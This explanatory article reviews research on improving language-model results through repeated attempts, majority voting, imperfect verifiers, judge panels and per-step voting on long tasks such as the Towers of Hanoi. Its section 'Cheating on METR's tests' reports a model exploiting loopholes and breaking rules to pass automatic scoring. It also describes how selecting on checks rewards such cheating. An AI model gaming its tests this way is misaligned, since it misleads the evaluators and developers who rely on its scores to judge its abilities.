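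There is another reason to doubt the result for Claude. Mehta also measured how often an attempt's answer differed from the one the model gave when told to answer immediately, without working through the problem. This is a property of individual attempts, so its average shouldn't depend on how many of them go into a vote. For Claude, it was 27% with one attempt, 89% with five and 66% with twenty, which suggests that something else changed between the runs. Mehta's explanation is that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several solutions, but the attempts in a vote are separate, and no copy knows how many others there are.

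A firmer test would need more problems, and ones that the strongest models don't already solve easily. If the theory is right, voting should help these models most on questions where they are often wrong but rarely give the same wrong answer.

### Stopping early

Voting with a fixed number of copies wastes many attempts. If the first three copies agree on an easy question, the next 97 probably won't change the result. Komiyama and colleagues let the number of votes vary. After each new answer, their procedure estimates the odds that the current leader is the model's most common answer, reserving some probability for answers that haven't appeared yet. It stops when the odds pass a threshold the developer sets.

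With GPT-OSS-20B on the 500 MATH problems, an average of three votes per question did as well as a fixed ten, and an average of about ten did as well as a fixed 100. The saving in computing was smaller than the saving in votes, because the procedure stops early mostly on easy questions, for which the model also writes shorter solutions.

Feng and colleagues fix the total number of votes for a set of questions and give each new vote to a question where the leading answer is least secure. On average, their method needed 6.8 times fewer votes than plain voting. They also calculate that if a developer knew in advance how close the vote on each question would be, the ideal split would give no votes to nearly tied questions, since each vote would do more good elsewhere.

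Neither method raises the maximum accuracy that voting can reach. They find a model's most common answer with fewer copies, and they calculate the odds that an answer will win the vote, not the odds that it is right. On the AIME question where both models favoured 147, any such method would eventually settle on 147.

### Mixing models and weighting votes

To raise the ceiling, the developer has to change what they count. One option is to pool votes from several models, so that an answer common in only one of them may lose. Komiyama and colleagues show how to calculate the best weight for each model using a set of questions with known answers.

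On the 2025 AIME, the best mixture scored 93.3% and its best member scored 90.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. The paper is inconsistent about which second model supplied the extra correct answer, but the details for each question point to Phi-4-reasoning, which won question 30 with 30% of its votes. A mixture's weights also have to carry over to new questions. When Komiyama and colleagues set the weights on the 2024 AIME and tested them on the 2025 one, 106 of 165 three-model mixtures did at least as well as their best member and 59 did worse.

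Voting can also give more weight to attempts that look reliable. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) do this without asking the model how confident it is. They cut off each solution three quarters of the way through, have the model write the rest again, and check whether it reaches the same answer. If it does, that answer gets a full vote. If not, each of the two answers gets a smaller vote, such as half.

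Voting works because right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. Right answers were more repeatable than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four tests.

The effect on the ceiling is easiest to see with two possible answers. When a solution's endings disagree, both answers get the same partial vote, so only solutions whose endings agree affect the result. Suppose 30% of the solutions are right. Then about 20% of all solutions are right and have endings that agree (0.30 × 0.66), while about 15% are wrong and have endings that agree (0.70 × 0.22). The right answer wins, although it would lose a plain vote 30 to 70.

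Iwase and colleagues prove that the right answer wins a large weighted vote whenever its share is above w/(r + w), where r and w are the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on the science problems, this threshold is 25%, compared with 50% in Condorcet's theorem.

The weighting also saves computing, reaching the same plateau as plain voting with a median of 4.6 times less generated text. How much it raises the ceiling depends on the model and the test, because a mistake that a model makes every time looks as reliable as a right answer. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, a small Nvidia model, reproduced 45% of its right answers to the science problems and 37.5% of its wrong ones, so the threshold would only fall to about 45%. GPT-OSS-120B did much better on the 2025 AIME, but it also reproduced 62% of its wrong answers there, which puts the threshold at 39%.

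## How far do repeated attempts go when the checker makes mistakes?

A verifier can accept a right answer that a vote would discard, but software tests, reward models and AI judges make mistakes far more often than proof checkers do. They reject some right answers, which mostly wastes attempts. They also accept some wrong ones, which limits the success rate no matter how many attempts are made.

### The precision ceiling

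Suppose the six relatives can't get to the keypad but can phone a neighbour who once used the door code. The neighbour recognises the right code nine times in ten but also accepts one wrong code in ten. The relatives read out their codes until the neighbour accepts one, then post it to the friend.

Let t be the chance that a verifier accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

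- It is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability a = tp.
- It is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability f(1 − p).
- The verifier rejects it, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + f(1 − p).

After a rejection the copies try again with the same odds as before. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability a/s, whether it came from the first attempt or the fiftieth. The chance that the verifier accepts anything within n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n, by the same reasoning as for coverage. Multiplying the two gives the success rate:

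success after n attempts = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

SPLIT, Iyengar's method for dividing a computing budget between attempts and checks, is based on this formula. The formula also holds if the developer makes all n attempts first and then picks one of the accepted attempts at random.

As n grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so success can't exceed a/s, the precision ceiling. With p = 0.4, six relatives get the friend in 82% of the time, compared with 95% at the keypad. Sixty relatives would get the friend in only 86% of the time. The table applies the neighbour's error rates (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) to the three copies from the earlier table on retrying.

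| Attempts | p = 0.9 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.05, perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 27% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 69% | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 78% | 25% | 40% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 79% | 32% | 92% |
| No limit | 98.8% | 79% | 32% | 100% |

With the same verifier, an accepted answer is much less likely to be right on a harder task. Before the check, the odds that an attempt is right are p to 1 − p, and acceptance multiplies them by t/f, which is 9 here. At p = 0.3, the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a 79% chance of being right. At p = 0.05, they rise from 1:19 to 9:19, a 32% chance. Wrong attempts are so common on the harder task that the few the verifier accepts still outnumber the right ones.

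An employer who wants 99% reliability therefore needs a better checker for harder work, as well as more copies. If the checker still accepts 90% of right answers, it can accept at most one in 12 wrong answers at p = 0.9, one in about 260 at p = 0.3, and one in about 2,100 at p = 0.05.

If the copies can't do a task at all, a perfect verifier rejects every answer, and the developer knows that the task is unsolved. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers (f = 0.1) has a 90% chance of accepting at least one within 22 attempts, and the developer could mistake that answer for a correct one.

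False rejections do less damage, provided there are enough attempts. Halving both t and f leaves the ceiling unchanged and roughly doubles the number of attempts needed. With a single attempt, though, a verifier can lower the success rate. In the first row of the table, it drops from 90% to 81%. Iyengar found the same effect in the records of an AI agent working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The agent fixed 32.5% of the issues it tried with one attempt each. When a second model read each fix and rejected those it rated unlikely to be right, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected good fixes and the agent had no more attempts to replace them.

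A very good verifier may never reach its ceiling in practice. Iyengar proves that, after n attempts, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most n × f, where f is the false acceptance rate, compared with a verifier that makes the same false rejections but never accepts a wrong answer. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, the loss is therefore at most one percentage point over 100 attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, the number that Brown and colleagues made, the bound rises to 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

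### What software tests let through

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on real code. One of its two problem sets was HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises that each come with a few tests. Other researchers had since written many more tests for them. Stroebl's group used the original tests as the verifier and the longer set as the truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the longer set counted as a false acceptance. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per exercise.

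One exercise asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also dropped the decimal part of each number, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on empty lists or were too slow on large inputs. A few of these failures are debatable, since the exercises don't always specify how to handle unusual inputs.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of the process, extending one that Davis and colleagues had proposed for AI judges earlier that year. It divides the exercises into easy and hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, 58% of the exercises were easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and 42% were hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accepted every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If Llama tried each of 100 exercises until a program passed, these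 figures would give the following results.

| Attempt that passes the tests | Right programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Third | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Any later attempt | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| Total (rounded) | 71.6 | 28.4 |

Most of the easy exercises are finished after one attempt. Later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where most of the programs that pass are wrong. As a result, from the third attempt on, retrying adds more wrong programs than right ones.

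The best number of attempts then depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a right program does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. At ten times as much, the developer shouldn't use the model at all, because the 11 wrong programs from the first attempt outweigh the 56 right ones. These calculations treat computing as free. In the group's measurements, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Some families of models could make many more attempts before extra ones did more harm than good, especially when wrong programs did little harm, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

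The less often a model succeeded in one attempt, the larger the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For several models, this left the precision ceiling below GPT-4o's success rate in a single attempt, so no number of copies of those models, checked by those tests, could have matched one copy of GPT-4o.

Iyengar analysed the same records and presents the result as a replication, but found the opposite trend. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. Suppose Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. Then 88% of the Vicuna programs that pass are right, compared with 97% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's wrong programs pass more often, but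 in this example it writes so few of them that its accepted work is still more reliable.

A false-accept rate therefore describes a checker paired with a particular model, so a developer who switches to a better model has to measure it again. Adjusting the pass mark may be enough for verifiers that give scores, but a fixed set of software tests has no pass mark to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. With the pass mark adjusted for each Llama model to accept 90% of its right answers, only 9 did.

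These results come from short exercises with human-written tests and mostly from older models. Much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, which weren't rare. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises in one analysis, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. When Iyengar used the example tests published with CodeContests problems as the verifier, most problems had no false acceptances, but a few had many.

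The formula also helps with forecasting. Iyengar fitted it to 32 attempts per problem on MATH and CodeContests, with a simulated verifier that sometimes accepted wrong answers, and predicted success rates for up to 8,192 attempts. Its predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law, which keeps predicting gains after the success rate has levelled off. With CodeContests' own tests as the verifier, the formula's advantage over the power law shrank to 0.6 points.

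### Picking the highest score

With best-of-n, a developer submits the top-scoring attempt instead of setting a pass mark. With ten attempts, the winner typically comes from the top-scoring tenth of what the model produces, and with 1,000, from the top thousandth. Iyengar proves that as n grows, the success rate approaches the share of right answers among the very highest-scoring attempts, so with enough attempts, how well the scorer sorts the rest no longer matters.

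Making more attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one can lower the success rate if a rare kind of wrong answer gets an unusually high score. Suppose 30% of attempts are right, 69% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong in a way that scores higher than everything else. The scorer ranks every right answer above the ordinary wrong ones. Success rises from 30% with one attempt to 88% with ten, because ten attempts usually include a right answer and seldom include one of the 1%. It then falls to 61% with 50 attempts, 37% with 100 and less than 1% with 500.

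In the same example, a developer could set a pass mark that lets through both the right answers and the 1%, then choose at random among the attempts that pass. Success would rise as attempts increase and level off at 97%. Submitting the highest-scoring attempt does better only when wrong answers are rarer among the top scores than among the other passing attempts.

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested for this pattern using a model's confidence in its own answers as the score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question in a mathematics test 64 times. The researchers measured confidence in several ways and, for each measure, submitted the answer with the highest confidence. With most measures, accuracy stopped improving or fell after 16 attempts. Most also favoured longer answers, and one gave high scores to responses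 that contained no answer, which the researchers left out of the comparison.

Kang and colleagues chose among attempts using self-certainty, a measure of how strongly the model favours some next words over others at each step. Results kept improving up to 64 attempts. But on mathematics problems with definite answers, this method did worse than a plain vote with the same number of attempts, which they attribute to samples with artificially high confidence.

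Their remedy combines voting with the model's confidence in each attempt. In one example, a customer buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, so the right total is $64. Of six attempts, three answered 50, two answered 64 and one answered 12.5, and the model was most confident in 12.5. A plain vote would have chosen 50, and picking the most confident attempt would have chosen 12.5. The combined method ranked the attempts by confidence and gave six votes to the highest, five to the next, and so on down to one. This gave 64 nine votes and the other two answers six each.

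Scoring can also hurt results when it is applied to unfinished answers. Some systems use a verifier to score partly written solutions and continue only the most promising ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that this did better than plain repeated attempts when there were few samples, but eventually did worse as the number of samples grew. The pattern held for two small models, two sets of mathematics problems and two kinds of verifier. The paper attributes the worse results to verifiers misranking the candidates.

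### Asking more judges

A developer who doesn't trust one judge can ask several and accept an answer only if most of them approve. If the judges' mistakes were independent, nine judges with the neighbour's error rates would together accept about 99.9% of right answers and 0.09% of wrong ones. At p = 0.05, the precision ceiling would rise from 32% to 98%.

Lu (2026) shows in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that if each independent check of an answer is right at least two times in three, a majority of N checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). At that rate, 83 checks are enough to bring the error below 1%. But the proof requires independence, and Lu points out that repeated calls to AI judges aren't independent when their mistakes are correlated. A wrong answer that convinces one judge tends to convince others.

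Iyengar measured this using answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the 500 MATH problems and the verdicts of eight AI judges. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of right answers but also 51% of wrong ones, so one judge's approval less than doubled the odds that an answer was right.

On MATH, asking a random judge nine times and taking the majority vote raised the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, and the rate for wrong answers rose faster. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

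| Test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | up 5% | up 3% | −0.3 to +0.1 points |
| GPQA | down 25% | up 7% | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

The gain on GPQA grew with the number of attempts, from 1.2 points with four to 4.8 with 64. Iyengar proves that extra judges lower the precision ceiling if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, and raise it if the factor is smaller.

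The reason is that a large panel accepts whatever more than half of its judges would accept. Suppose 60% of wrong answers each convince three-quarters of judges, and the other 40% each convince one judge in 20. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a very large panel accepts 60%. If 90% of right answers convince every judge and the rest convince none, a single judge and the panel both accept 90% of right answers. At p = 0.4, the ceiling falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel. But if every right answer convinces 60% of judges, a single judge accepts 60% of right answers and the panel accepts them all, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

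A developer who relies on judges' average error rates can also overestimate how much a panel will help. Iyengar's prediction of the gain on GPQA from those averages was at least twice the real gain, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. Calculating the gain from the judges' verdicts on a sample of questions gave almost exactly the right figure.

Judges also differ in quality, and a plain average or majority vote gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one. Weighting judges by quality normally requires a set of questions with known answers. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each judge's quality from how often the judges agree. If their mistakes are independent, the covariance between two judges' verdicts is the product of two numbers, one for each judge's quality. Three judges give three covariances, which is enough to solve for all three numbers.

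For example, suppose half the answers are right, and the covariances between judges 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Judge 1's number is then the square root of 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, or 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3. The method must assume that most judges do better than chance, because otherwise it couldn't tell good judges who agree from bad ones who agree.

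The independence assumption fails here too. The original version of this method, from 2015, did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 tests with AI verifiers. Lee and colleagues therefore adjust the pass mark for each verifier until the verdicts look as independent as possible. They can measure this independence without knowing the answers. Their method beat the plain average and the majority vote on every test but one, a set of olympiad problems where the plain average was already about as good as any combination. It was also competitive with Weaver, a 2025 method that combines weak verifiers using some known answers. But if all the verifiers prefer the same wrong answer, no weighting will reject it.

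Combining verifiers also doesn't guarantee good results on every benchmark. On the 500 MATH problems, Iyengar found that submitting the answer Weaver scored highest succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for having judges select the answer. On GPQA it succeeded only about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from asking a single judge once.

### Cheating on METR's tests

The function that cut off decimals passed its tests by accident, but models also find ways to pass a check without doing the task. METR's time horizons depend on automatic scoring, and in June 2026, METR (2026) reported that such cheating had kept it from getting a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counts an attempt as cheating when the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole,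 according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

R&D World gives the three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon that METR calculated.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

All three estimates come from the same run of tests, so the 24-fold difference between the lowest and the highest is due entirely to scoring. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes much of the data on the longest tasks, which is why the margin of error is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

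Even the lowest figure could be too high, if METR missed some of the cheating, or too low, if the model could have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest one way models come to behave like this. Developers often train models on attempts that passed an automatic check, which can reward models for exploiting any weaknesses in the check. A developer who then uses the same check to choose among many copies' attempts will also select for cheating. Suppose a model does a task honestly in 10% of attempts and cheats in another 20%, and the check accepts both. However many copies the developer runs, only a third of the accepted attempts will be honest on average.

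## Can voting at every step carry a long task through without errors?

The votes and checks described so far apply to finished answers. When a task has many steps that depend on one another, a developer can also run a vote or a check after every step, before the next copy builds on a mistake. Engineers have made hardware reliable this way since the 1950s.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

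The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in lectures in 1952, when computers relied on vacuum tubes that often failed. He proposed sending each signal along several lines and, at every stage, passing the lines through parts that each take three inputs and output the majority value. These majority parts can fail too, but if each gives the wrong output less than one time in six, errors don't build up from stage to stage. With majority parts that fail 1% of the time, the error rate on a line settles at about 1.03%, because two of the three inputs are wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. Almost all of that error comes from the last part the line passed through, however many came before.

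Engineers commonly use a simpler version, triple modular redundancy, in which three identical units do the same job and a voter passes on the majority output. If each unit works 99% of the time, the majority is right 99.97% of the time. The computer that steered the Saturn rockets used three copies of its circuits and, because a single voter could fail too, three copies of each voter.

Where the votes take place also matters. Suppose a calculation has 100 stages, each unit works 99% of the time, and faulty units all produce the same wrong output. A single chain of units succeeds 37% of the time. Three complete chains with one vote at the end do worse, at 30%, because each chain is wrong more often than not. Using the same number of units but voting after every stage raises the success rate to 97%.

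### How MAKER works

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to copies of a language model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for 20. When leading models of the time tried to write out the whole solution, they usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

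In MAKER, each copy chooses a single move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it outputs the next move and the resulting position. It isn't given any moves before that, because models make more mistakes as the text they process gets longer.

MAKER has several copies work on the same move and counts identical replies as votes. Before counting, it discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because either fault is a sign that the copy's reasoning has gone wrong. It keeps collecting replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the resulting position to the copies that make the next move.

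### The odds of winning by k votes

Suppose copies give only two answers to a step, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The mirror image is a sequence of the same length that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every sequence, so the odds that the right answer wins are p^k to (1 − p)^k, and its chance of winning is:

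1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the task has s steps and their errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is this number multiplied by itself s times:

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The table gives the results for a million steps when copies are right 99% of the time.

| Lead needed (k) | Wrong steps expected | Chance of no wrong steps | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | practically zero | 1.0 million |
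| 2 | 102 | practically zero | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 1.03 | 36% | 3.1 million |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 million |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds a third to the cost and makes success nearly certain, where failure had been probable. Meyerson and colleagues assume that all wrong copies give the same answer because that is the hardest case for the vote, but real copies often give several different wrong answers.

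### What the votes cost

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. A 95% chance of completing a million steps without errors requires about 4 votes per step at p = 0.99, 10 at p = 0.9, 210 at p = 0.6 and 21,000 at p = 0.51.

Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. At p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead just one vote larger. The lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total number of votes grows as s ln s. The copies can vote on a step at the same time, but the next step has to wait for the result. At two seconds per step, a million steps would take about 23 days, however many copies the developer had.

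The cost grows much faster if each copy handles several steps, because MAKER then has to compare whole sequences of moves. A copy gets a sequence of m moves right with probability p^m, and few wrong sequences match because errors can occur in many places. To estimate how many replies are wasted, Meyerson and colleagues count only votes for the right sequence and for one rival that differs from it by a single error. A reply supports one of these two with probability p^(m − 1), so the cost per step is proportional to 1/p^(m − 1), which grows exponentially with m.

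At p = 0.99, giving each copy ten moves instead of one adds about 9% to the total cost. A hundred moves per copy roughly doubles it, even though there are fewer votes to win and a smaller lead is enough. A thousand moves per copy multiplies it by about 17,000. These figures assume that copies make errors at the same rate on long sequences as on short ones, which favors the long ones.

### The million-step run

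Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the success rates and costs of several models on a sample of steps. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. A stronger reasoning model would have cost more even if it had never made a mistake, because a million steps need at least a million attempts. With a required lead of three votes, gpt-4.1-mini completed the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

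MAKER's single run of a million steps without an error suggests that its error rate is probably below three in a million, but at three in a million a second run would succeed only about 5% of the time. The argument that MAKER would succeed again therefore depends on the formula. The run gives the formula some support, because the number of undecided steps shrank exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicts.

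The errors weren't fully independent, though. The group counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two in the whole run. The count was much higher when the researchers accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and lower when they discarded both. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

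One step took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some copies read the list backwards. They treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg where the top disk was really disk 2, so they moved disk 13 there, which is illegal. In the replies printed in the paper, the copies that made this mistake wrote the new position in two different ways, which split the votes for the illegal move. A program that checked whether moves were legal would have discarded both versions.

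### What the researchers supplied

The instructions gave MAKER's copies a two-part rule for solving the puzzle, so they didn't have to work out a method themselves. If the previous move was not of the smallest disk, the copy was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. A few lines of code can apply the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can devise one.

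The puzzle also suits voting because mistakes on it are mostly random slips. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a ten-disk version with shuffled labels and an algorithm in the prompt. Their failures fitted a pattern of small random errors that accumulate, rather than a breakdown in reasoning.

Hanoi is also easy to hand over, because a list of which disks are on which peg contains everything the next copy needs to know. In most work, the next copy has to rely on notes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the errors that copies avoid by starting afresh with the information lost in each handover. If each handover had about a 2% chance of losing something important, which is the paper's illustrative figure, a chain of 100 copies doing one step each would lose something important about 86% of the time. Voting on the steps wouldn't prevent this,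 and voting on the notes is hard because two good summaries rarely match word for word.

Splitting up the work can still help. Anchan and Sen had a model reconcile a ledger and measured how its errors grew as its output got longer, and how much it lost in handovers. From these figures they predicted that, for any ledger longer than about ten entries, handing over to a fresh copy every five entries would do better than using one copy. It did better at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100 entries).

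Someone also has to find a good way to divide up the task. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which plain voting on whole answers did better on almost every test than six systems that automatically organise teams of copies. But an expert-designed division of labour raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5.

Meyerson and colleagues tried having the copies divide up the task themselves. On multiplication problems, some copies proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces. The voters chose from a list of candidates, so the proposals didn't have to match. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The results are preliminary, according to the researchers, and come from a task that has a known method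 and one right answer.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

Voting at each step depends on the right answer being the model's most common answer at every step. A model that is consistently wrong about one question on a 100-question test loses one point, but a model that is consistently wrong about one step in a million-step chain fails the whole task. If copies are right only 40% of the time on one step and otherwise all give the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four lowers that to 16%.

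Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle. Checkers Jumping starts with n red and n blue pieces on opposite sides of an empty square, and the player has to swap the two groups in (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. As in MAKER, each copy received a strategy and made one move, and a lead of three votes decided each step. These are the success rates for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025:

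| Pieces per side | Moves | One attempt per step | Vote at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% |

Voting raised the success rate from near zero to nearly 100% on the puzzle with 16 pieces per side, but had no effect on the shorter one with 15. The result depended on whether the puzzle contained a position that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong. With 15 pieces per side, the model was wrong more than half the time on a few steps and almost never on the rest. Pushkin and Abbé found no such steps in the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, where the error rate of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, never exceeded 8% on any step.

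Most of the mistakes in Checkers Jumping came from miscopying the board. The models usually chose the right move but dropped or added a letter in a long row of identical ones. Copying is easier in the Towers of Hanoi because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but didn't test it. They also found that different models struggle with largely different steps, so a group of different models might get past some of those steps.

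They doubt that discarding suspicious replies, as MAKER does, would solve the problem, because a model can be confident in a wrong position. But in the hard steps they describe, the wrong boards were too long or too short. MAKER's filter for the Towers of Hanoi rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar program that counted the checkers would probably have removed these errors, which voting couldn't.

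Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy, LEAD, first has several copies propose the next move and accepts it if they all agree. If they disagree, copies write out the next eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before, and vote on the disputed move. They report that this solved the puzzle with 15 pieces per side every time and the one with 17 in 80% of runs. For o4-mini with 13 pieces per side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens to make 195 moves, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary step voting. With 17 pieces per side, GPT-5.2's copies agreed on wrong moves so often that the researchers had to raise the number of copies required to agree from 17 to 70.

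Wrong plans can be harder to filter out than wrong boards. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied votes on whole workflows, which are plans for using several software tools in sequence. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, two different ways of generating candidates led to the same wrong winner on 14 of the 15 tasks where both votes rejected an available right plan. With GPT-4o-mini, the first method's vote rejected an available right plan on 22 tasks, and the second method's vote chose the same wrong winner on only 5 of them. Many of the wrong plans had a valid structure but used a poorly chosen tool or missed a dependency between steps, so a format check would not have caught them. These were votes on complete plans, not single steps, but they tested planning, which MAKER's copies didn't have to do.

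### Checking steps instead of voting on them

A verifier can accept the right move even if most copies get it wrong. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of voting and verification on chains of dependent steps.

They first prove a lower limit on the number of samples needed when nothing checks the work. In their model, a path forks at every step, and a wrong turn leads into a branch that looks just like the right one, so nothing later reveals the mistake. A developer can take as many samples as they like at each fork but can't go back. For a 95% chance of completing a million steps when copies are right 60% of the time, any voting rule needs an average of at least about 92 samples per step. MAKER's rule needs about 210, so a better way of counting votes could reduce the number of samples by at most a little over half.

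With a perfect verifier, a developer can retry each step until the verifier accepts the result. This takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that a copy gets the step right, so a step that copies get right only 20% of the time takes five attempts on average. The number of attempts per step no longer grows with the length of the task.

An imperfect check lets some wrong steps through, and they accumulate. If copies are right 99% of the time and the verifier, like the neighbour in the earlier example, accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, about one accepted step in 900 is wrong. Over 100 steps, checking each step once raises the chance of success from 37% to 89%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance with checking falls to 33%, and a million steps would contain about 1,100 errors.

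The developer can run several checks on each step and accept it only if all of them approve. If the checks are independent, each approval divides the odds that the step is wrong by nine. The table gives the average number of calls per step, counting attempts and checks equally, for a 95% chance of completing a million steps. It assumes that wrong answers all match and that checking stops at the first rejection.

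| Right answers per attempt | Voting | Perfect check | Imperfect checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 60% | 210 | 3.3 | 19 |
| 20% | always fails | 10 | 40 |

If copies are nearly always right, voting takes less compute than using a mediocre checker. As steps get harder, the compute needed rises steeply for voting and slowly for checking. But the last column assumes independent checks, which panels of AI judges don't provide. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, requiring more approvals can raise the error rate if some wrong answers pass every check, because each extra check also rejects some right answers.

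A developer can also check the work every few steps and, if it fails, return to the last position that passed. Checking less often reduces the cost of checks but wastes more work when a step goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues show that the best interval is roughly the square root of c/e, where c is the cost of a perfect check relative to one attempt and e is the chance of an error per step. If copies are wrong 1% of the time and a check costs as much as four attempts, their exact formula gives an interval of 18 steps. The average cost is then about 1.5 attempts per step, compared with five if every step is checked. The best interval gets longer as models improve, whereas in MAKER's formula the smallest possible pieces are best.

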